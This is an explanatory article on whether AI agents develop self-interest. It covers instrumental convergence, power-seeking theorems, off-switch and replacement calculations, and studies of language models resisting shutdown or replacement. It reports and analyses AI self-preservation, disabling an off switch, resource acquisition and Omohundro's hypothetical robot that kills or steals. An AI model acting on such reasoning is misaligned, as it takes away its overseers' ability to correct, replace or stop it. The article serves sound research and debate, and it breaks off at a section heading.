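# Selfishness and efficiency in AI systems: whether self-interest arises and whether it is useful

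## What it would mean for an AI system to be selfish or efficient

An artificial intelligence (AI) agent is a software system that takes in information and chooses actions to pursue an objective. Its designers or users assign that objective, such as winning at chess, answering customers or writing software. Since at least 2008, when the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro published a paper on the basic drives of AI systems, researchers have debated whether an agent that pursues its assigned objective well will also start to protect itself and gather resources, and whether this self-interest would make it better or worse at its work.

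The debate became more practical with large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can now also operate other software. In experiments by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and by the research groups Palisade Research and Apollo Research, some of these models acted to preserve themselves. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, attributes this to goal-directed activity combined with tools and awareness of the situation, rather than to a survival instinct. Judging such a claim requires knowing what would count as self-interest in a machine. Researchers use the words "selfish" and "efficient" in several senses, and some disagreements come from mixing them up.

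### Goals and utility

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues only because it helps with another goal. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), illustrates the difference with air travel. Everyone on a plane has a ticket because they wanted to go somewhere, not because they have a separate drive to buy tickets. A chess program likewise seems to protect its pawns, but it will sacrifice one when that gives the best chance of winning.

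Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, applied the distinction to survival. Humans seem to place some final value on staying alive. A designer could build an artificial agent that places none on it, but in many situations that agent would still have an instrumental reason to keep running, because it can do more to achieve its goal if it does.

Economists and AI researchers often describe an agent's final goals with a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that rank higher. Since actions rarely have certain results, the agent compares expected utilities. For each action it multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by the probability of that outcome, and adds up the products:

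EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

where a is an action and o runs over the outcomes. If a delivery robot's utility is 1 for a delivered parcel and 0 for a lost one, a route with a 90% chance of success has an expected utility of 0.90. The agent takes the action with the highest figure. Final goals sit inside U. Instrumental goals do not appear in U at all, and an observer can only infer them from which actions come out on top. Nobody writes such a function into a language model, so for these systems the formula is a way of describing a pattern of choices, and it fits only as far as the choices are consistent.

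### Kinds of self-interest

An agent has instrumental self-interest if it protects or enriches itself only as far as this serves another goal. It has final self-interest if it values its own survival or gain as an end in itself, even when this harms its assigned objective.

Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, formally defines two kinds of interest in survival. An agent with a final interest in continuing maximises the expected number of future moments at which it is still running, with later moments counting for less. An agent with an instrumental interest maximises the expected total reward for its task, and survival matters only because an agent that has stopped running collects no more reward. In most environments both agents avoid shutdown, so Altman argues that someone who watches only their behaviour cannot reliably tell them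 apart. Altman proposes to look for the difference in a statistical model fitted to records of an agent's moves. In small simulated grid worlds, with agents whose objectives Altman had set, the method separated the two types without error, but it also wrongly flagged 40% of a group of erratic control agents, so it is still some way from being a usable test.

Instrumental and final self-interest need different remedies. An agent whose self-interest is only instrumental has no reason to resist shutdown once shutdown no longer threatens its goal, for example because another system will carry on the work. An agent with final self-interest would still have a reason to resist, so developers would have to change what it values.

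Language models learn from text that humans wrote, so they can show imitated self-interest, meaning self-interested words or acts copied from human text or from a role, with no stable goal behind them. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, give the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which reportedly told a user that, between the user's survival and its own, "I would probably choose my own". Most characters who say "I" in the training text are human and fear death, and many fictional AIs turn on people to save themselves. A system that continues text plausibly will sometimes continue it as one of these characters.

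Shanahan and colleagues compare this with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays it thinks of an object and sticks to it. A language model makes up answers that fit its earlier ones, and if the player regenerates the final reveal, the model may name a different object. A character with a will to live may be no more fixed than that object. However, their argument concerns models straight after their initial training on text, and developers now put much work into giving a model one steady character afterwards. If that character protected itself in every setting, even when this harmed its work on a task, little would distinguish imitated from final self-interest. Imitation can also do damage, because if a model with access to email or a bank account plays a threatened machine, its messages and payments are real.

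An agent can also be selfish on behalf of its user. A shopping or scheduling assistant may press its user's interests against everyone else's while having no interests of its own. Its conduct can look greedy from outside, but it results from the objective the assistant was assigned. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, notes that a language model loses nothing when taxes rise or jobs disappear, though it may still reflect the interests of the institutions that built it.

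### Three senses of efficiency

In everyday speech, efficiency means achieving more of a goal with the same time, money or computing power. Omohundro used the word in this sense when he listed efficiency among the drives he expected advanced systems to have.

The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses "instrumental efficiency" in a more demanding sense. According to Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an agent is instrumentally efficient relative to an observer if its strategy always does at least as well, by the agent's own preferences, as the best strategy the observer can think of. A modern chess program is efficient in this sense relative to an ordinary player. When it makes a strange move, the player should conclude that the move is better than it looks, not that the program likes moving that piece. Companies don't meet the definition, since outsiders can often name a mistake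 that a firm has been making for years. According to the article, there was no known agent that met it outside narrow domains. Because the definition refers to the agent's own preferences, an agent can be perfectly efficient in this sense and useless to the people who built it.

For a group, efficiency means the greatest total benefit, whoever receives it. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, measured it for agents that each served a different user. In one of their four environments, 4 to 16 researchers shared one night's computing budget, which was too small for all their jobs, and each had an agent to submit and cancel jobs. The score was the value of the finished work as a share of the best achievable total. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents scored 30%, even though they could message one another, while a single Opus 5 agent acting for everyone scored 64%. For the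 smaller Claude Sonnet 5, the scores were 12% and 32%.

That gap seems to have come from having no one to set priorities, rather than from greed. When Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent told to rank the jobs by value, Claude teams serving four or eight users overtook the single agent. Without a lead agent, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four agents to sixteen. Agents built on some other companies' models cancelled or shrank their peers' jobs without consent several times in each run, but those runs usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without such interference.

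An agent that works for one person can raise or lower the group's total gain, depending on the rules under which it interacts with others. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates users who give their agents either "selfish" or "collective" instructions, with more successful attitudes spreading among the users. It reports that in groups of 64, the selfish attitude took over in every game and the group's welfare was poor. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) reports a negotiation experiment with 243 people in which groups gained the most in total when participants could hand the bargaining to an autonomous agent. The agents made offers that also benefited people who had no such help.

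### The replacement test

Final and instrumental self-interest lead to different behaviour at least when a system could be replaced by a better one. Suppose a system succeeds at its task with probability 0.90, and its operators propose to replace it with one that would succeed with probability 0.95. The original system has some say in the decision. Let its utility be 1 if the task succeeds, whichever system does the work, plus w if the original system survives.

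- Staying in place has an expected utility of 0.90 + w.
- Giving way has an expected utility of 0.95.

The two are equal at w = 0.05, so the system accepts replacement below that value and resists it above. With w = 0, its self-interest is purely instrumental, and it has no reason to stay once something better can do the job. With w = 0.10, it compares 1.00 with 0.95 and resists, and the assigned objective loses five percentage points. The system has made no mistake by its own preferences, so it would still count as efficient under Arbital's definition.

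If the successor is instead worse, with a success probability of 0.80, giving way is worth 0.80 and staying is worth 0.90 + w. A system then resists whether w is zero or large, so we cannot infer its motive from its resistance. An ordinary shutdown is a more extreme case, because nobody takes over the task and giving way is worth zero. Experiments can run into this problem. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two prominent studies of self-preservation in language models and notes that in one of them a harmful act was the only option that preserved the model's goal. It concludes that the evidence cannot yet separate instrumental self-preservation from simpler patterns that the scenario's design triggers.

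The test has limits even when the successor is better. If a system gives way, this shows only that its w is below 0.05, and detecting a weaker attachment to survival would require a smaller performance gap. But replacing software takes time and can go wrong, and if the expected loss is larger than a small gain in performance, a system with w = 0 should also argue for staying. The calculation also assumes that the system's final goal is its assigned objective. If training has left it with a different final goal, it may resist a successor that is better at the assigned task but would neglect that goal, even if w = 0. Resistance to a better successor is therefore evidence that something, possibly survival, competes with the assigned objective.

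*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) accounts for switching costs by putting each of 1,000 upgrade decisions to a model twice, telling it once that it was the system in use and once that it was the proposed replacement. The replacement was always better on average, by up to five percentage points. A real switching cost should weigh the same in both roles, so if a model recommends keeping the old system when it is the old system and installing the new one when it is the new one, its answer depends on its role. This could still be imitation, because a model that simply argues for whichever role it is given would change its recommendation in the same way.

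### What the "self" could be

The quantity w is the value of the system's own survival, but it is unclear what survival means for software. A human being has one body, and its death is a fairly unambiguous event. A language model exists primarily as its weights, the billions of numbers set by training that determine how it responds. A company can store the weights in a file and run many copies at once. A single chip may handle many conversations in parallel, and a single conversation may move between data centres in New York, Texas and California.

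Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, use these facts to argue against identifying the individual with a piece of hardware. The model in the abstract is not a much better candidate, since it never changes and behaves very differently from one conversation to the next. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, identifies the individual with a virtual entity tied to a conversation thread, which can continue even if the company switches models partway through. Jonathan Birch doubts that anything persists, because little besides the written transcript and the unchanging weights connects one step of text generation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that Birch underestimates the connection, because a model generating each new word draws on stored results from processing all the earlier ones. In Llama 3 70B, a small model by current standards, this amounts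 to 64,000 links by the 101st word or word fragment. They prefer to identify the individual with either the model as it runs in one conversation or a persona, which is the character the model presents in one conversation or across many.

The choice between these candidates changes what a self-interested system would do. Suppose the proposed successor to the system with w = 0.10 is an exact copy on another machine. If the system's "self" is its weights, the copy preserves it, so w counts equally for both options and gives the system no reason to resist replacement. If its self is the process now running, the copy does not preserve it, and the system resists. If its self is its goal, any successor with the same goal preserves it, and self-interest becomes hard to distinguish from dedication to the task. Bostrom expected something close to this for software that can duplicate itself. He thought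 it would give higher priority to keeping its goals unchanged than to keeping any particular copy running.

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested the idea on five openly available models. They trained versions of each on 1,200 short dialogues that defined what "I" refers to, including what counts as the same self, which changes it survives and when it ends. The dialogues contained no preferences, intentions or value judgments. They then proposed shutting the model down, deleting its weights and giving its work to a substitute that would do it equally well. In the replacement test's terms, the performance gap was zero, so any positive w should tip the decision. The table shows how often the models agreed to this proposal.

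| What "I" refers to | When that self ends | Agreed if the substitute was identical | Agreed if it was unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | – | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | No copy of them exists | 74% | 18% |
| Running process | The process stops | 11% | 5% |
| Model family | No member of the line is left | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | No system pursues it | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | Nothing has them | 84% | 13% |

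The models trained to identify with their running process refused nearly every time, while those trained to identify with their weights mostly agreed as long as the same weights survived elsewhere. When asked to approve an extra copy of themselves that would not benefit the task, the untrained models agreed 15% of the time, and the four groups trained to identify with something that could exist in several copies agreed between 42% and 53% of the time. These were all answers to hypothetical multiple-choice questions, and no model could act on them. Still, they suggest that a description of what a model is can lead it to make self-protective choices that nobody trained it to make. Hao and Ho point out that the documents in which OpenAI and Anthropic set out how their models should behave largely leave open what "I" refers to.

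### When a system counts as selfish

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich dispute the argument that natural selection will breed selfish AI. Their criterion in *The Selfish Machine?* would count an advanced system as selfish to the extent that its own continued existence, and perhaps its reproduction, is among its "unconditional goals", whatever its designers want. This is close to final self-interest. A system that stays in operation only for the sake of its task does not meet the criterion, because its goal of continuing is conditional on the task. The phrase "to the extent" also makes selfishness a matter of degree, as w is in the replacement test.

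Boudry and Friederich call a system selfish in the literal sense only if it has some conception of what it is, how people trained it and how it affects the world. A chess program has no such conception. One can predict its moves by treating it as if it wanted to win, but calling it selfish is a figure of speech. The "selfish gene" of evolutionary biology is also a figure of speech. Biologists describe genes as if they schemed to copy themselves, and genes that are selfish in this sense can produce altruistic animals.

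The criterion doesn't require consciousness. A system can hold accurate information about itself, rank outcomes and choose among actions whether or not it has subjective experience, and the replacement test depends only on what it chooses. Migliarini and colleagues define self-preservation as a tendency to resist shutdown or modification even when this conflicts with the assigned objective, and they state that "self" in their definition implies no subjective experience. For a similar reason, Chalmers uses the term "quasi-desires" to discuss what a language model appears to want without first settling whether it has a mind. Consciousness would matter a great deal to whether shutting a system down could harm it, but an operator who needs to know whether the system will allow the shutdown doesn't have to settle whether it is conscious.

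## Why an efficient agent would protect itself: the argument and its limits

An agent could have final self-interest because its designers built it in, or because training happened to produce it. Omohundro argued that even an agent without final self-interest would protect itself, because doing so would help it achieve an ordinary goal such as winning at chess. He made the argument in a conference talk, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), a paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and an article, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013).

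### From goals to drives

Every action uses resources. In his talk, Omohundro lists four basic ones: space, time, matter and free energy, which is energy that can do useful work. An agent with more of these can better achieve almost any goal.

An agent can also waste resources because its preferences are circular. Omohundro imagines someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. This person could drive around the three cities forever, using up time and fuel and ending up where they began, which is a loss by their own standards. Omohundro calls such a flaw a vulnerability and argues that a system able to modify itself would look for its vulnerabilities and remove them. He adapts a theorem from older work in economics, which implies that an agent with no vulnerabilities must choose its actions as an expected-utility maximiser would.

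Such an agent in effect converts resources into expected utility. Omohundro derives four subgoals from this, which he calls drives:

- Efficiency: getting more from the same resources.
- Self-preservation: avoiding futures in which the agent has stopped running, because its goal usually goes unmet in them.
- Acquisition: getting more resources.
- Creativity: finding new ways to raise expected utility.

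A drive in this sense is a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom thinks the word is misleading because it suggests an inner urge that willpower may or may not overcome. Most people file their tax returns for instrumental reasons, for example, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

In the 2013 article, Omohundro applies the argument to a chess robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot has a reason to prevent anyone from unplugging it, because it would then win no more games. Omohundro does not assume that it values its own existence. If it expects a roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill that person, and nothing in its utility function counts against murder. It also has a reason to rob banks, because the money would pay for chess books and tutors.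 It would resist being given the additional goal of playing checkers, because it would then play less chess.

The weakest step in the argument is from avoiding waste to full rationality. Bostrom points out that removing inconsistencies takes effort, and that an agent loses little by keeping some if it doesn't expect anyone to exploit them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is also sceptical that optimisation will turn every agent into an expected-utility maximiser. But self-protection requires much less than full rationality. An agent with circular preferences about cities could still work out that a chess robot can't win games if it is unplugged.

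### The resource balance principle

Omohundro's efficiency drive comes with a rule for dividing resources among the parts of a system. His example is the design of a human body. A bigger heart pumps more blood and bigger lungs take in more air, but the chest has only so much room. If a little extra space would do more good in the heart than in the lungs, the designer should take it from the lungs. The best design is the one where a little extra space would do equal good in either organ. Omohundro calls this the resource balance principle. If part *i* of a system receives an amount rᵢ of some resource, the condition is

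∂EU/∂r₁ = ∂EU/∂r₂ = … = ∂EU/∂rₙ

Each term is the gain in expected utility from giving that part slightly more.

Suppose the chess robot divides 100 processors between searching for good moves and storing old games. If one more processor would bring three extra wins a year in search but only one in storage, moving a processor from storage to search gains about two wins. Each further processor moved gains fewer wins in search and loses more in storage, so the robot should stop when the gain equals the loss. Omohundro applies the same rule to memories. A system should keep a full record of an experience that could save it later, compress a less useful one and forget one that will never help.

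The principle also applies to the agent's own memories, processors and program, since these are resources too. The agent keeps each one only as long as nothing else would make better use of the space. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain, which it no longer needs.

Protection has to compete for resources too. Let the chess robot spend an amount x of its budget B on guarding itself and the rest on chess. If P(x) is the probability that it keeps running and W(B − x) is the number of games it wins if it does, its expected number of wins is P(x) × W(B − x). This is highest where

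P′/P = W′/W

so the robot should stop buying protection once a little more money would raise its chance of survival by a smaller percentage than it would raise its wins. A robot that spent everything on armour would be as inefficient as one that spent nothing.

The same reasoning applies to the agent as a whole. If its hardware would win more games running a different program, an agent that only wants games to be won should give up the hardware. Efficiency alone therefore gives an agent no reason to favour itself. Omohundro does offer an instrumental reason, arguing that even a system that has copied itself will usually want to survive because it is more certain of its own commitment to its goal than of anyone else's. This reason would weaken if the system could check what the others were going to do.

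### Bostrom's convergence thesis

Bostrom generalized the list of drives into the instrumental convergence thesis. According to this thesis, some instrumental goals would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goals, across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources.

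Even an agent that places no final value on survival has a reason to preserve itself, provided that its goal extends some way into the future. A goal that looks finite may meet this condition. Bostrom considers an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could count them repeatedly, because every check slightly raises the probability that there really are 32. As long as the agent has no better use for its time and resources, it has a reason to keep checking.

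Bostrom notes that gathering more resources may not be worthwhile for an agent without technology that makes it easy, and that an agent among equally powerful rivals may have no opportunity to do so. He also warns against relying on instrumental reasons for good behaviour. An agent that cooperates with people only because this serves its goal would stop as soon as something else served that goal better. The same is true of an agent that protects itself only for instrumental reasons, and a small calculation shows what its self-protection depends on.

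### A robot with an off switch

Suppose a robot has a single task, with utility 1 for success and 0 for failure. It will succeed with probability 0.95 unless its operators switch it off first, which they will do with probability 0.10. If they do, nobody else will do the task. The robot could disable the switch, but the time and effort would reduce its expected utility by 0.02.

- Leaving the switch alone is worth 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855.
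- Disabling it is worth 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93.

The robot does better by disabling the switch, although its utility function mentions neither the switch nor its own survival.

Suppose that a successor takes over after a shutdown and succeeds with probability q. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 0.855 + 0.10q, which reaches 0.93 when q is 0.75. The robot should therefore leave the switch alone if the successor would succeed at least 75% of the time. The successor can be considerably worse at the task than the robot because disabling the switch guarantees a loss, while the shutdown might not happen.

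| Situation | Leave the switch | Disable it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No successor | 0.855 | 0.930 | Disable |
| Successor succeeds 60% of the time | 0.915 | 0.930 | Disable |
| Successor succeeds 75% of the time | 0.930 | 0.930 | Equal |
| Successor succeeds 95% of the time | 0.950 | 0.930 | Leave |
| No successor, disabling costs 0.10 | 0.855 | 0.850 | Leave |
| No successor, shutdown has probability 0.02 | 0.931 | 0.930 | Leave |

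In general, if s is the probability of shutdown, p the robot's own chance of success and c the cost of disabling the switch, the robot gains by resisting only if

s × (p − q) > c

If the robot also placed a final value w on its own survival, as in the replacement test, the successor's probability of success would have to be at least 0.75 + w. If w were above 0.25, the required probability would exceed 1, so no successor could meet it.

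How strongly an agent protects itself also depends on how its goal is worded. In his talk, Omohundro assumed that an agent assigns the lowest possible utility to any outcome in which it dies. That fits a chess program whose utility is the number of games it wins itself, since a successor's wins wouldn't count, but not a robot whose goal is for a parcel to arrive, whoever carries it. A designer who rewards a system for its own successes, rather than for the result, can make it behave as if it had final self-interest, even if the reward never refers to survival.

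### Theorems about optimal agents

The robot's numbers apply to one goal in one situation. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines what holds for most goals. It uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves among a finite number of states. The agent's actions determine the probabilities of the next state, and a reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy yields more reward.

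"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a state as roughly the average reward an agent could achieve from there, across many possible reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one gets 2/3, because that is the average of the higher of two random draws. Having more options therefore gives an agent more power, even when its reward function is unknown.

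The proof works by swapping rewards. An agent might face a fork where the left path leads to one resting place and the right path leads to two. Whenever a reward function makes left the better choice, swapping the reward on the left with one on the right makes right better. So left is never optimal for more rearrangements of the rewards than right is.

Models of this kind often represent shutdown as a terminal state, which the agent can enter but never leave. Suppose an agent can end up in shutdown or in any of three other states, and four different rewards are assigned, one to each state. Of the 24 possible assignments, only 6 give shutdown the highest reward. In the other 18, an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future would avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal policies tend to avoid immediate death in the video game Pac-Man, where staying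 alive keeps thousands of outcomes within reach, even though most of the reward functions they count look nothing like the game's real score.

The theorem assumes that the environment is finite and fully visible to the agent and that the policy is optimal, and "most" means that every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally. The result about shutdown also requires the agent to optimise average reward over the long run. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies in complex environments are rarely optimal and that designers try to choose good reward functions, though they expect the main conclusions to generalise. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), drops the optimality assumption and extends the result to many other decision procedures, provided that changing their parameters can direct them towards different outcomes.

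Neither extension includes successors. A terminal state never changes, so nothing that happens after shutdown can add to the agent's reward. The same is true of Altman's formal definition of instrumental self-preservation. These models describe the first row of the table, where nobody takes over the work, and don't show what an agent would do in the fourth row.

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) focus on resources. Their model divides the universe into regions, and the agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on each region's state. The agent's resources determine which actions it can take. Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask what happens to a region whose state doesn't affect the agent's utility, which could be the region where people live.

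Some actions yield more resources than they use, as solar panels do when they return more energy than it took to build them. Suppose such actions are possible in the region the agent is indifferent to, and the resources they yield would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without any outside resources. Then every optimal strategy extracts some resources from that region. This still holds if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than anything it could lose in the region.

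In a toy example, an optimal agent may change a region whether or not it cares about what happens there. Each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many bits as possible to be 1, except in one region that it doesn't care about. It can destroy a bit to gain a unit of energy, and it can spend a unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1. If enough zeros remain elsewhere, the agent destroys every bit in the neglected region, or all but one. If it does care about that region, it sets bits there to 1 and destroys what is left over for energy.

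This supports the acquisition drive better than it supports self-preservation. The agent in the model has no body and exists outside the universe it acts on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say they could represent its death by adding a rule that removes all its useful actions when certain regions enter certain states, but they call such solutions "somewhat ad hoc". If the agent's hardware occupied a region whose state it didn't value, the theorem's logic would apply there too, and the agent would strip its own hardware for parts whenever that produced a better result overall.

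### Whether most goals favour survival

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow doubts that the convergence thesis holds for most of Bostrom's list. Part of the criticism is that something can be useful to have but not rational to pursue. In an earlier draft, Gallow gives the example of becoming a billionaire. The money would help with most goals, but few people try to become billionaires because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to improve its own intelligence first, since that would delay the delivery. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad draws the same distinction within Bostrom's definition.

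The off-switch calculation includes this distinction, since it subtracts the cost of resistance before comparing the options. But the distinction alone doesn't settle whether the robot resists, because that depends on the size of the cost. The robot resists at a cost of 0.02 but not at 0.10. Some defenders of the thesis expect costs to fall as systems become more capable. Gallow replies that a cost is just something the agent doesn't want, so we can't assume that costs will be low for an agent whose desires we know nothing about. That is right when we know nothing about the agent's desires, but less convincing when the cost is time or electricity that the agent needs for a known task.

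Gallow's main results concern an agent whose desires are picked at random from all possible desires. In a single choice between two acts with different consequences, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. Gallow does find that rationality favours choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires or allow more choices later. But he finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or gaining resources.

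Omohundro and Bostrom were mainly concerned with how an agent puts itself in a better position for later choices, which a model of a single choice leaves out. Tarsney models these later choices as a tree of decisions and chance events that ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. Each strategy gives the agent a particular set of probabilities for those outcomes, called a lottery. Tarsney says that one position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some additional ones. An agent with random goals is then more likely to choose the more powerful position, because it can never do worse there and may do better.

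Survival seems to fit this definition. A dead agent can do nothing, so only one lottery remains. A living agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, but it also has other options.

Gallow and Tarsney reach different conclusions about survival partly because they describe outcomes differently. Tarsney treats being dead and being alive but idle as equivalent, which he acknowledges is an idealisation. Gallow allows outcomes to include which act the agent chose, so random desires can favour dying as such, and this offsets the desires that favour living. For an agent built to deliver parcels, Tarsney's description seems more natural, since the agent probably cares about the parcels and not about its own condition. But his argument has a gap when a better system will start work only once the old one has stopped, because the old one cannot get the same result by staying on and doing nothing.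 Shutdown then offers a lottery over outcomes that survival doesn't, and neither option's set of lotteries contains the other's.

Tarsney proves that gaps of this sort are unavoidable, because no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict what agents with random goals will prefer. His proof uses a pair of options. When there are three possible outcomes, the first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each.

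| Agent's goals | Value of ruling one out | Value of raising one |
|---|---|---|
| Two outcomes are good, one is bad | 1 | 4/5 |
| One outcome is good, two are bad | 1/2 | 3/5 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection against the one outcome it dislikes, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one outcome it likes. We can't say which option gives an agent more power, in a sense that would predict its choice, without knowing which kind of agent it is.

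Tarsney thinks this matters less if a system has a real chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost every goal would benefit from that, so many agents would make large sacrifices or take large risks to get it. In a world where many powerful parties check one another, instrumental convergence may predict rather little. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also question how strong the motive is. States seek power too, but they don't necessarily destroy all their competitors, since they may place some value on the welfare of people elsewhere.

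All these results about "most goals" apply less well to real systems, because developers don't choose goals at random. Tarsney says he has given no reason to treat the goals of future AI agents as random, and Turner and colleagues make a similar qualification. The theorems are most useful as a warning about goals that developers failed to specify or didn't notice. When we know a system's goal, using that goal in the calculation is better than counting all the goals the system could have had.

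### The timing problem

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute another item on the list, the claim that rational agents will preserve their goals. They argue that giving up a goal does not make an agent fail to take a required means to any goal it has. The agent hasn't failed while it still has the goal, and by the time the goal goes unmet, the agent no longer has it.

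In an online discussion of the paper, a critic of the argument gives an example. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. She paints all day and doesn't press the button. According to Southan and colleagues, she is never instrumentally irrational, because on the second day she no longer wants a blue wall. The critic replies that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and can see that she must keep the goal to achieve it.

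Southan and colleagues anticipated this reply. They accept that an agent would normally be irrational to deprive itself of the means it will need later, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself. The exception is hard to justify for an agent that maximises expected utility, because such an agent judges the whole future by its current utility function. If a blue wall is worth 1 and an unfinished wall 0, pressing the button is worth 1 and not pressing it is worth 0, whatever Marian will want tomorrow.

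An agent could instead judge each future moment by whatever goal it will have at that moment. But one participant in the discussion points out that it would then have a reason to give itself an extremely easy goal immediately. Southan holds that an agent may also judge the future by its present goal while disregarding failures that come after it has dropped that goal. He agrees that preserving a goal is usually instrumentally rational, and denies only that rationality requires it. He also allows that AI systems might preserve their goals for other reasons, such as people building them to care about the future in a certain way.

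The timing problem might extend to survival, since a system that has stopped running no longer has the goal it fails to achieve. The same reply would apply, because the robot still has its task when it chooses whether to disable its switch, and it compares 0.855 with 0.93 by the standard of that task. The timing problem does show that the drive depends on how an agent evaluates the future, not just on whether it has a goal.

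### Goals that stop with the system

In an essay published by Human Progress, Boudry argues that the convergence thesis credits machines with the persistent goals of evolved animals. A chess program doesn't resist when someone switches it off one move before checkmate, because its "goal" concerns only the current game, or even the current move. He proposes that designers always make goals conditional, so that a system pursues its objective only while it is running and remains subject to new instructions. They could add a rule that any resistance to shutdown reduces the system's reward to zero.

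The calculation partly supports him. If the robot's score counts only the cases in which nobody switches it off, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.95 and disabling it is worth 0.93. If disabling the switch brings the reward down to zero, the robot does better by leaving it alone, which is worth 0.855. Either rule would remove the reason to disable the switch. A real chess engine also can't interfere with its power supply, because it can only choose moves.

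Both rules can fail. A robot whose score leaves out runs that end in shutdown has a reason to get itself switched off whenever it expects to fail, since that keeps the failure off its record. A penalty for resisting shutdown covers only what the designers count as resistance. Omohundro observed that a system can also protect its goal by copying itself or creating other agents to pursue it, and it could do so long before anyone tried to shut it down. Some designers also won't want a goal that ends with the current run. Tarsney expects developers to build increasingly independent agents because agents that carry out complex plans can replace human labour. In 2016, Benson-Tilsen and Soares thought it was not yet clear how to build a capable system that reliably lacked such incentives. Boudry is right that self-preservation doesn't follow from intelligence alone, but his remedy depends on designers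 specifying the conditions correctly.

### When the drive is strong, weak or absent

Whether the robot should disable the switch depends heavily on the length of the task. Suppose the probability of shutdown is only 0.001 and nobody would take over. For a single task, disabling the switch would gain 0.00095 and lose 0.02, so the robot should leave it alone. If a shutdown would end a series of 100 such tasks and the 0.02 is lost only once, the expected gain rises to 0.095 and the robot should disable the switch. Omohundro's chess robot, whose goal is to win as many games as possible, is an extreme case of such a series, while an ordinary chess engine is close to the opposite extreme.

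The drive is therefore strongest in an agent that has much work left, judges the future by its present goal, expects to be shut down and has an easy way to prevent it. The agent must also understand its situation. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be more likely to recognise instrumental reasons, so a system might begin to protect itself only once it becomes more capable, even if its goals stay the same.

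An agent has less reason to protect itself when resistance has a high cost or is likely to fail, when little work remains, or when an adequate successor would take over. How good the successor must be depends on the amount of work. With a shutdown probability of 0.10 and a one-time resistance cost of 0.02, a successor that succeeds 75% of the time is good enough for one task. For 100 tasks, it must succeed at least 94.8% of the time, almost as often as the robot itself. An agent that suspects its replacement has a different goal should expect less from it, and may therefore resist a system that is in fact better.

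An agent has no drive to protect itself if it knows that its successor is at least as good by the agent's own goal. The difference p − q is then zero or negative, and no amount of remaining work can make resistance worthwhile. The drive is also absent if the goal lapses at shutdown, or if the agent has a strong enough aversion to resisting. Tarsney accepts that such an aversion could override the instrumental reasons to resist. Developers would have to add the aversion, since it doesn't arise from pursuing an ordinary objective.

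## Whether self-interest is worth having as a goal: the theoretical case

An agent that protects itself only as a means to its task has to work out each time whether protection would help. If it nearly always would, the agent's designers could save it this calculation by making survival a final goal, which in the replacement test means raising w above zero. Yudkowsky argued against this in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), seven years before Omohundro's paper on AI drives. He had in mind an AI that derives everything it does from a few final goals written by its programmers.

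### Self-concern as an addition

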